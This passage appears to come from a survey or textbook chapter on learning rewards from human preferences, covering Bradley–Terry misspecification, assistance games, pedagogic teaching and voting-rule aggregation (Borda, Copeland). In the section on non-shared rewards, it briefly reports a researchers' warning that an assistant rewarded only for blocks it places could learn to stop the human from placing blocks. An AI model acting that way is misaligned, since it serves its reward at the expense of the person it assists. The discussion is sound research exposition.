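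*ELSPR* (2025) suggests two other reasons why a judge's choices might form a cycle. The differences between answers may be too small to notice one at a time, as with the odds in Tversky's gambles, or the judge's criteria may conflict. Suppose a judge ranks three answers X, Y, Z for accuracy, Y, Z, X for brevity and Z, X, Y for tone, and picks whichever answer is better on more criteria. X beats Y on accuracy and tone, Y beats Z on accuracy and brevity, and Z beats X on brevity and tone. The paper is about language models as judges, but the choices of a person using this rule would also form a cycle.

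Recent human data give little direct evidence about cycles in one person's preferences. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found that votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, contain a larger cyclic component than sampling noise can explain. But these votes come from many people, and averaging the preferences of people with different rankings can create cycles even if every individual is consistent, which *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets rarely ask the same person about the same output twice, so researchers cannot use them to determine whether an individual's preferences form cycles.

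### What Bradley–Terry recovers when it is wrong

People can also have a consistent reward for every answer and still choose in a way that Bradley–Terry cannot fit. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the answers are almost equally good from pairs where an important difference is hard to see. In his model,

log-odds of choosing A over B = default tendency + attention × (a − b),

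where attention can vary from pair to pair.

Suppose A is the best answer to the carpet question, B is second best, and C, which recommends bleach, is the worst. B's page of instructions warns against bleach, so annotators who compare B with C see the problem at once, but many who compare A with C miss it because A doesn't mention bleach. With 100 judgements per pair, they might choose as follows.

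| Pair | Observed share | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 55% | 41% |
| **B over C** | 90% | 76% |
| **A over C** | 55% | 69% |

The majority is right about every pair, but Bradley–Terry ranks B above A. Every pair appears equally often, so total wins decide the ranking, and B has 135 to A's 110. Many of B's wins come from its comparison with C, where C's fault was easy to see. Xing gives an example with the same structure. A search for cycles would find nothing wrong, but the data clearly violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to beat C at least 90 per cent of the time.

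More comparisons of the same kind would not correct the ranking. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting Bradley–Terry gives the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by the average KL divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the model is wrong, its rewards therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer asks about and how often. In the carpet example, if annotators had compared A with B 1,000 times instead of 100 and still chosen A 55 per cent of the time, the model would have ranked A first.

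A good fit can also be misleading. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry can represent the data exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. A developer who takes "good" answers from one program and "bad" answers from another meets this condition. The reward for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often the good source produces it and how often the bad source does, regardless of what people think of the answer.

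A reward model can also fit badly because it cannot tell some answers apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the model's excess loss over a perfect predictor of the choice probabilities exactly into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the model's features are too coarse to separate answers that people treat differently. Agreement cost arises when no single scale can reproduce the preferences that those features capture.

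In one example, people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each two thirds of the time. If the features cannot distinguish X from Z, the best model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Its extra loss is about 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. With finer features that separate all three answers, the loss is the same, but all of it is now agreement cost. The log-odds around the circle add up to 3 log 2, while differences in reward around a circle must add up to zero, so the best prediction is still 50 per cent for every pair.

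Dong and colleagues also found in experiments that the total loss was often lowest with features of intermediate detail. Adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a model could ignore them. The higher loss with more detailed features therefore probably came from limited data or imperfect training. The split is still useful to a developer, because better features can reduce embedding loss but cannot remove a cycle.

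### How much a wrong model of people costs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of human behaviour must be. They studied learning from demonstrations, in which a machine infers a reward from a person's actions, and proved one pessimistic and one optimistic theorem.

The pessimistic theorem covers actions on a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. It shows that there is always some possible person for whom the machine infers a badly wrong reward, whatever actions it observes and however small the permitted difference between the assumed model and the person's real behaviour. The squared error is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards. Hong and colleagues prove this by imagining a person who, under certain rewards only, is strongly drawn to the exact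 actions in the data. The affected ranges of action are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes, but maximum likelihood relies on those actions to infer the reward.

Real people are unlikely to behave like this, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. A paired comparison also has only two outcomes, so there is no narrow range of outcomes where such a quirk could go unnoticed. But near-unanimous choices cause a milder version of the problem. A small change in behaviour, from choosing one option 99 per cent of the time to 99.9 per cent, raises the Bradley–Terry gap from 4.6 to 6.9.

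The optimistic theorem gives a limit on the damage:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × model error.

Here the model error is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model. The theorem requires that, for both the real person and the assumed model, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c as a function of the reward. Roughly, this condition rules out people who become less likely to choose chocolate as their reward for chocolate rises. When it holds, halving the model error halves the upper limit on the squared error. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they give a simple navigation problem that does not.

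The limit can be loose. For one pair under Bradley–Terry, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is also the information in an answer. If reward gaps can be as large as 3, the smallest curvature c is about 0.045, and the multiplier 2/c is about 44.

In simulations, the error in the estimated reward grew gradually with the error in the model. Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model closer to this program, the estimate of the reward improved. The reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, so the result may not extend to preferences as complicated as those between essays.

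Small errors in the model of the teacher may be tolerable, but ignoring a large bias can be worse than learning nothing. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as optimism and short-sightedness. When the machine assumed a biased person was rational apart from random noise, its conclusions about that person's preferences were sometimes less accurate than its initial guesses.

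When the machine knew a person's bias, it could learn more from them than from a rational person. In one example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, so the machine learns nothing about that preference. But a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, while one who doesn't stays in lane. In small random problems, all but one of the biases tested improved inference at some strength, given enough data. Inference was also better when the machine knew the type of bias but not its exact strength than when it assumed random noise.

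Errors of a known kind carry information about the rewards, as with Thurstone's inconsistent judges. But Chan and colleagues gave the machine the correct type of bias to assume, whereas a developer would have to identify it from people who may have several biases at once.

### A checklist

A developer can run most of these checks on a small set of pairs before training a policy.

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
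|---|---|
| **Repeat some pairs on several later days** | People have no stable preference |
| **Reword the items or swap their positions** | People respond to the presentation |
| **Ask annotators what they take the criterion to mean** | People consistently judge different things |
| **Have one person judge all three pairs in a triple many times, then test weak stochastic transitivity** | The person's choices run in a circle |
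| **Test strong stochastic transitivity on the same data** | People treat near-copies as related, or overlook differences in some pairs |
| **Compare observed and fitted shares for each pair** | The link function is wrong, or no single scale fits |
| **Refit with different weights on the pairs** | The ranking depends on which questions the developer asked |
| **Refit with another plausible model of how people answer** | The rewards depend on an untested assumption about people |

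## Learning from a person who answers in order to teach

The models in the earlier sections treat a person's choice as an often noisy report of what she prefers. But a person who knows that a machine is learning from her may choose differently, because her choice also affects what the machine does later. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of making coffee. Making a cup efficiently while a robot watches doesn't show it where the spare coffee is, so someone who wants the robot to make the coffee tomorrow might stop to open the cupboard.

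### Two players and one reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this situation as a game between a human and a robot. They call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later papers often call it an assistance game. At the start, the human's goal θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At each step, both players observe the state of the world and take an action. Both receive the same reward, which depends on that state, their actions and θ. The world then moves to a new state. Each player tries to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

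The human gets no separate reward for teaching under these rules. She teaches because her total reward includes the rewards from the robot's later actions. Those actions depend on what the robot believes about θ, and her own actions change that belief.

In one example from the paper, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

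Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and an even mix throughout is worth 51. The human therefore does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. So even when a robot expects the human to act like an expert, doing so may not be the human's best response.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of behaviour in a simulated navigation task. In the first half, a simulated human steered around a grid while the robot inferred which areas were rewarding. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. In the paper's illustration, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other areas. The teaching human also visited a second good area. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards,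 the robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better when the human taught, whether the reward depended on three features of the grid or ten.

The robot did best when it expected the human teacher to be somewhat noisy. It learned nothing from her route if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted the same route, so she could not show which was right. The researchers designed her demonstrations to suit the robot's method of inference, which a real person would not know, so the experiment measures how much teaching could help rather than how much people would teach.

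### When the learner misjudges the teacher

Suppose a person values either only X or both X and Y equally, and a learner considers these two goals equally likely. The person picks one item, and the learner guesses her goal. If she values only X, she picks X. If she values both, a literal teacher, who thinks only about what she wants to have, picks at random. A pedagogic teacher picks Y, because someone who valued only X would never pick it.

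A literal learner assumes that the teacher is literal. If she picks Y, it knows that she values both. If she picks X, Bayes' rule gives

P(only X, given that she picked X) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3,

so it guesses "only X". With a literal teacher, this guess is wrong when she values both but happens to pick X, which occurs a quarter of the time. The learner therefore identifies her goal 75 per cent of the time. With a pedagogic teacher it is always right, even though it misunderstands how she chooses.

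A pedagogic learner assumes that the teacher is pedagogic. It makes the same guesses as the literal learner, so it also scores 75 per cent with a literal teacher. But it treats the answer X as proof that the teacher values only X, so it is certain even when it is wrong. The literal learner gives its guess a probability of only 2/3, so it still has a reason to ask another question before throwing Y away.

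The two learners make different guesses if the odds are uneven. Suppose only one person in five values X alone. When a person picks X, the literal learner's probability for "only X" rises from 0.2 to only 1/3, so it guesses "both" whatever the person picks. The pedagogic learner still guesses "only X" when the person picks X. The table shows how often each learner is right.

| | Pedagogic teacher | Literal teacher |
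|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic learner** | 100% | 60% |
| **Literal learner** | 80% | 80% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the payoffs always fall in this order. Let H₀ be a literal teacher and R₀ the learner that responds best to her. Let H₁ be a teacher who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the learner that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff that teacher and learner share, then

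U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The proof works for any game with a shared payoff, so it covers comparisons as well as demonstrations. It also holds for an imperfect teacher, as long as she does no worse than a literal one.

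A literal learner with a pedagogic teacher therefore never does worse than a pedagogic learner with a literal teacher. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer, which is true for a developer who wants to avoid the worst result. But the theorem does not show how much worse each wrong assumption is than the right one. In the table, the difference is 20 percentage points in both cases, so the pedagogic learner does better on average if more than half of teachers are pedagogic. A developer still needs to know how often people teach and how well they do it.

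### How people taught

To find out, Milli and Dragan used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk, who moved through grids of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned them 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. People in one group earned a bonus only for their own points. The researchers told the other group that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points too. People in this second group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly.

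As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner inferred the reward significantly less accurately from the first group than the literal learner did from the second. But the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic learner with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic learner was more accurate with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real people departed from the model.

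Some of the people asked to teach apparently did not, since the pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. In simulations where only 70 per cent of teachers were pedagogic, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner would still have been ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

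A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's moves much better than either model alone, but a learner that used the mixture inferred rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better for predicting what people do and worse for inferring their goals. For example, a model might predict better because it captures habits people have whatever their goal, which would not help a learner tell one goal from another.

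*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports better results with human teachers. On five-by-five maps of good, bad and neutral squares, a program drew ten arrows at a time, each suggesting a move from one square. A person who could see what the learner had learned so far chose the most helpful arrow. Each person taught two learners. One used only the chosen arrow, and the other also compared it with arrows the person had passed over. The second learner did significantly better on every map. The comparison did not help when a program picked the arrows at random, probably because the learner treated random choices as deliberate.

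The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Yuan and colleagues asked people only to pick the most helpful item from a short list, whereas Ho's participants had to plan a whole route and cared about their own points. A learner can more easily interpret a choice as teaching when it has access to the other options the teacher could have chosen.

### Computing a solution

Even with a perfect teacher, a developer would have to calculate how the robot should respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule that tells the human what to do under each possible goal. The coordinator only has to track the state and the robot's belief about the goal, but the number of rules grows exponentially with the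 number of possible goals. With three possible actions and six possible goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching through these rules. A Bellman update is a step in working out the value of a plan backwards from the end of a task. Since the human knows her own goal, and a plan for the robot specifies its response to each of her actions, a computer can find her best action for each goal directly:

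value of the plan = reward now + γ × the highest expected future value among the human's actions,

where γ is the discount on later rewards. To allow for a human who makes mistakes, the computer can replace this highest value with an average, weighted by how likely she is to choose each action.

They tested the method on a game in which a human and a robot prepare a dish that only the human knows. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the modified one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the modified one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. One of the games they solved had about ten billion states.

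The solutions include signals that nobody programmed. If the dishes are a sandwich and tomato soup, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes. One who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn, and the robot infers that she does not want soup. Waiting uses up a turn, but both dishes need bread and meat, so adding either would be more likely to confuse the robot. In a larger version, simulated humans who taught in this way got the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time. Literal humans got it about 70 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent if they also made mistakes.

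In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. To simplify the problem, the researchers built a fixed model of the human from recordings of five people, then looked only for the assistant's best response to it. An assistant trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO barely helped, because most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan.

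With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3 per cent. Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and a human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. For example, when a person broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to single moves in a building game. Because they fixed the human model in advance, their method does not predict how people would adapt their teaching to the assistant.

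In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) instead identify games simple enough to solve exactly. In these games, each goal must have an action that a pedagogic teacher would choose for that goal alone, and choosing it must let the pair do as well as they could if the robot already knew the goal. A computer then works out how a literal robot responds to a literal human, how a pedagogic human would respond to that robot, and finally how the robot should respond to her. The resulting pair of strategies is optimal, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

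Their analysis also shows a weakness of literal learners. In the X and Y example, let b be the learner's initial probability that the person values only X. After she picks X, the literal learner's probability rises to 2b/(1 + b), which is still below a half if b is less than 1/3. In that case, a person who values only X cannot convince the learner that she does, because picking X leaves the learner guessing "both" and picking Y confirms that guess.

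Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore argue, in response to Milli and Dragan, that a pedagogic learner gives people more control over the outcome, however accurate its model of them is. This is convincing for people who know what their choices signal. Someone who picks X at random would also have more influence on the learner, but in a direction she did not intend. They tested their claim on a simulated block-building task with two goals and no human participants, so the test cannot show which kind of person is more common.

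*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly while the human's goal changes. It gives both players efficient learning methods that together eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. For assistance games in general, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

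Halving the average shortfall from the 63 per cent level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players start with a shared code that links the human's actions to strategies for the assistant. The guarantee also requires the human to follow an algorithm that changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Real users are unlikely to do this without training.

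### Teaching through comparisons

These experiments used demonstrations or moves in a game, so they are only indirect evidence about paired comparisons. A person making comparisons could teach through her choice of pair. Suppose she cares either only about safe advice or equally about safe advice and brevity, and she may choose one pair of carpet answers to judge. She prefers A to C in either case, because the bleach in C would ruin the carpet, but she prefers the short A to the long B only if she cares about brevity. If she cares about both, she teaches more by comparing A with B.

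So a learner that knew she was teaching could conclude from "A over C" that she does not care about brevity, even though she would have answered that pair the same way under either goal. If the developer had picked the pair, this conclusion would be unjustified, like those Yuan's learner drew from random arrows. The data should therefore record who chose each pair.

When the developer chooses the pairs, a teacher can still exaggerate. A literal teacher who slightly prefers A to B will sometimes pick B, but a pedagogic teacher with the same preference might pick A every time to make the order clear. The learner would get the order right sooner but overestimate the gap in reward, and a policy trained on that estimate would favour A too strongly.

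A teacher who reports how strong her preference is might exaggerate to hurry a cautious learner. If the learner starts with an estimated gap of 0 and moves only halfway towards each report, a teacher whose true gap is 2 should report 4. She is trying to help, and the learner reaches the right estimate. But a developer who later used her report to train a less cautious learner could end up with an estimate of 4.

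Annotators of language models probably have little reason to teach in these ways, since each supplies a small share of the comparisons and seldom sees what the model has learned. Teaching is more likely when a person corrects her own assistant, because she can see the effect of each answer.

### When the reward is not shared

Assistance games assume that the robot's payoff is the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast such a robot with an employee, who has desires of his own. The robot in their game goes wrong only because it does not know the human's reward. A developer, however, has to build a robot whose payoff is the human's reward. To improve PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from placing blocks so that it could place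 them instead.

They also propose an assistance game for chatbots. One language model would play a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would have access to the task. But its reward would be the judge's verdict, which matches the user's reward only if the judge is right.

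The learner also needs a list of possible goals that includes the real one. If it gives a goal zero probability at the start, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the person does to signal it. The game also has only one human. If Ana and Ben want different temperatures from the same thermostat, there is no single θ to learn, and either of them may exaggerate for reasons unrelated to teaching.

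## Combining people who disagree into one reward

Standard preference learning fits one reward to everybody's comparisons, even when people want different things. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to cook for dinner. Answer A is a beef stew, answer B is a vegetable curry, and answer C is plain boiled lentils. Sixty per cent of annotators eat meat and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40 per cent are vegetarians and rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, so every disagreement is a real difference in taste. But the reward model has no information about who made each comparison, and it must give each answer a single score.

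Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and, when a developer pools data, the criterion used for each comparison. A public Anthropic dataset, for instance, mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness. The paper shows that fitting one reward to such data is equivalent to combining the preferences with a voting rule called the Borda count.

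### The Borda theorem

An item's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If comparisons are unlimited and every item has its own freely adjustable reward, the Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks items by their Borda scores.

To prove this, let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and suppose the developer draws both items in each pair from the same pool. Count an item's comparison with itself as half a win, so that every item faces the same opponents. When the reward r(y) rises slightly, the Bradley–Terry loss changes in proportion to

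average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)].

At the best fit this must be zero for every item, so

Borda score of y = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases with r(y). So one item has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof uses the same condition as Zermelo's update, that each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the result from Zermelo through several rediscoveries. The early versions assumed that Bradley–Terry was true, but the proof does not need that assumption, so the result also holds when people disagree. Direct preference optimization has the same property. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the answers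 whose probability it raises by the largest factor are those with the highest Borda scores.

For the three dishes, the shares are as follows.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (stew)** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B (curry)** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **C (lentils)** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B ranks first, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. B's fitted reward is 0.31 higher than A's, which predicts that only 42 per cent would choose A over B. If the developer removes C, A ranks first by 60 per cent to 40.

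### Is Borda a good rule?

The stew (A) is the Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers it to each of the other dishes. Many voting theorists think such an item should always win. But the curry is everyone's first or second choice, while the stew is the last choice of 40 per cent. A host who could cook only one dish might well choose the curry. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the appeal of Borda, which favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. The comparisons with C also give some information about strength of feeling, since they show that vegetarians prefer even plain lentils to the stew.

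Critics reply that broad acceptability can reward blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader.

| Reward | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Type 2** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Type 3** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. Readers prefer it to each alternative only 50.3 per cent of the time if they choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, but two thirds of them prefer it if they choose without errors.

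A more serious objection is that the ranking can depend on the pool of alternatives whenever people's choices do not fit Bradley–Terry. In the three-dish example, B ranks first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers the developer draws. Below that, A ranks first.

To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated the reward of each response option for different political groups, and calculated Borda scores. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking in 306 questions, or 20 per cent, and the top option in 136. These results show that the problem can arise without contrived numbers, but they are weak evidence of how often it affects chatbots, because the comparisons were simulated and picking a survey option that describes your views is different from wanting an outcome.

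### Near-copies as extra votes

Language models often produce several versions of one answer. Suppose the model writes three more versions of the stew recipe with slightly different wording. C is now only one of six answers in the pool, and the stew recipes rank above the curry. Adding three copies of the curry recipe instead would also make the curry lose.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an answer hardly changes the existing rewards and the copy gets almost the same reward as the original. They prove that the standard fit lacks this property. To fix this, they weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, then multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of its two answers. If each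 dish originally had a weight of a third, the four stew recipes would share roughly that third, C would keep its weight, and B would rank first again.

The repair assumes that people feel much the same about answers that are close together, so the developer needs a measure of distance for which this is true. A poor measure may treat a recipe that says to add peanuts and one that says never to add them as near-copies, though they are very different for someone with an allergy. The weights only stop the result from depending on how many near-copies the model produced, and they don't show that B deserves to win.

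Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on language-model answers to a single prompt, with other language models as annotators. Adding near-copies of answers changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones. The test supports the theorem, but it involved no people, so it doesn't show how well the distance measure matches human judgement.

### How a fitted model can overrule everyone

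If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda score, because it wins at least as often against every other answer. A reward model that scores all answers with the same parameters may not preserve this order. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues that a reward computed as a weighted sum of an answer's features can reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem covers a broad family of training losses, including Bradley–Terry.

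Suppose a reward model's only inputs are how spicy a recipe is and how clear its instructions are. Sixty per cent of people like spice and 40 per cent dislike it. Everyone likes clarity, but half as strongly as they like or dislike spice.

| Recipe | Spice | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | 0 | 0 |
| **Mild, slightly clearer** | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Medium, confusing** | 1 | −1 |
| **Hot** | 3 | 0 |

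Everyone prefers the clearer mild recipe to the other mild one. In every other pair, the 60 per cent choose the spicier recipe and the 40 per cent choose the milder one. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives spice a weight of 0.17 and clarity a weight of −0.07. The clearer mild recipe therefore gets a lower reward than the other mild one, even though everyone prefers the clearer one.

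This happens because the majority for the spicier recipe is always 60 per cent, however large the difference in spice, but a weighted sum predicts a larger majority for a larger difference. A negative weight on clarity reduces the mismatch by raising the predicted majority for the confusing medium recipe over the mild ones, where the difference in spice is small, and lowering the predicted majority for the hot recipe over the medium one. The unanimous pair has little influence on the fit because its two recipes differ only slightly.

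Later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the result to richer reward models. These theorems show that a reversal can happen, but not how often. A developer can check for one by testing whether the reward model agrees with the annotators on pairs where they were unanimous.

### Identical votes with different stakes

Another problem arises even when there are only two answers to compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out makes the chatbot slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

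Comparisons may not show how much is at stake. Let the gap be a student's reward for an answer without the grant minus their reward for one with it. Suppose students choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Here are two possible populations.

| Population | Students | Gap | Chance of choosing the answer without the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | All | 0.41 | 60% |
| **Second** | Two thirds | 2.19 | 90% |
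| | One third | −7 | 0.1% |

In both populations, students choose the answer without the grant 60 per cent of the time. That answer's average advantage is 0.41 in the first population and −0.87 in the second, so the best answer for welfare, the average reward across people, differs between the two. If the gap for the poorer third of the second population were −20, the share choosing the answer without the grant would fall by only 0.03 percentage points, but its average advantage would fall to −5.2.

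When Thurstone's single judge chose one specimen over another 60 per cent of the time, that indicated a weak preference. In anonymous data from a crowd, the same figure may come from weak preferences that everyone shares or from strong preferences that conflict. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with two annotators, two items and unlimited comparisons, any method's estimate of the average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. The exception, according to Halpern and colleagues, is a linear link function, for which the average choice probability determines the average difference in reward between the items. A later section covers limits on how much welfare a method can lose.

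Scores avoid this problem in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on people's true rewards would recover the average. But people use rating scales differently, and comparisons cannot separate the scale of a person's rewards from the sharpness of their choices. Averaging rewards across people therefore requires an assumption about how their scales compare.

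### Taking the majority verdict first

A developer who wants the majority's choice rather than the highest average can have several annotators judge each pair, then replace their answers with the majority verdict before fitting the rewards. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat by majority. This follows from the Borda theorem, because every win share is now 0 or 1. The stew beats two dishes, the curry beats one and the lentils beat none, so the stew ranks first.

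This requires more annotators per pair, and it discards the size of each majority, so a 51 per cent majority counts as much as a 99 per cent one. If a chatbot then always gives the winning answer, it also ignores the minority, an objection Xiao and colleagues raise themselves.

They also argue that ordinary training already behaves this way, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair, and a single label is always unanimous. They suggest this helps explain why the standard method works well in practice. But the winner among the labels may differ from the population's. If a different random annotator judged each pair of dishes, the fit would put the stew first 36 per cent of the time and the curry first 40 per cent. In the remaining 24 per cent, the labels would form a cycle and all three dishes would tie. A reward model trained on thousands of similar prompts would average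 over many such labels, which probably brings its ranking back towards the Borda ranking.

### Asking each person for more

A second judgment from the same person can distinguish weak agreement from strong conflict. If students in the Pell Grant example judged the pair twice, independently, 36 per cent of the first population would choose the answer without the grant both times, compared with 54 per cent of the second. The developer needs to know which judgments came from the same person, but not who that person is.

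In practice, people remember their answers, so it is better to ask about two different pairs. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under this assumption, a developer can learn only the average of people's weights from one comparison per person, but can learn how the weights are distributed across the population from two. The developer could use that distribution to pursue goals other than the highest average reward, such as avoiding answers that are very bad for some people. However, the paper also assumes that everyone's weight vector has the same length, which means that nobody has more at stake overall than anyone else.

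Shirali and colleagues use paired answers to correct direct preference optimization. Their starting point is the approximation

average choice probability ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V,

where m is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap across people, and σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. Standard training leaves out the second term. To estimate V, they train a model to predict how often the same person would choose the same answer twice, subtract the square of how often people choose it once, and divide by the squared slope of the logistic function at m.

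In a simulation with three types of user and 40 possible answers, standard training favoured compromise answers, while the corrected method favoured the answers with the highest average reward. The approximation is most accurate when people's gaps are similar and least reliable for a small group with a lot at stake, because someone with a gap of −7 makes almost the same choices as someone with a gap of −20.

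A developer can also ask people to pick the best of three answers. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that such choices can reveal almost everything about how rewards vary together across people, if the rewards follow a certain kind of model. The third option helps because, as with the car and the two buses, choices among three can show that two options are nearly the same, which choices between pairs do not. But annotators have to read three answers for each choice.

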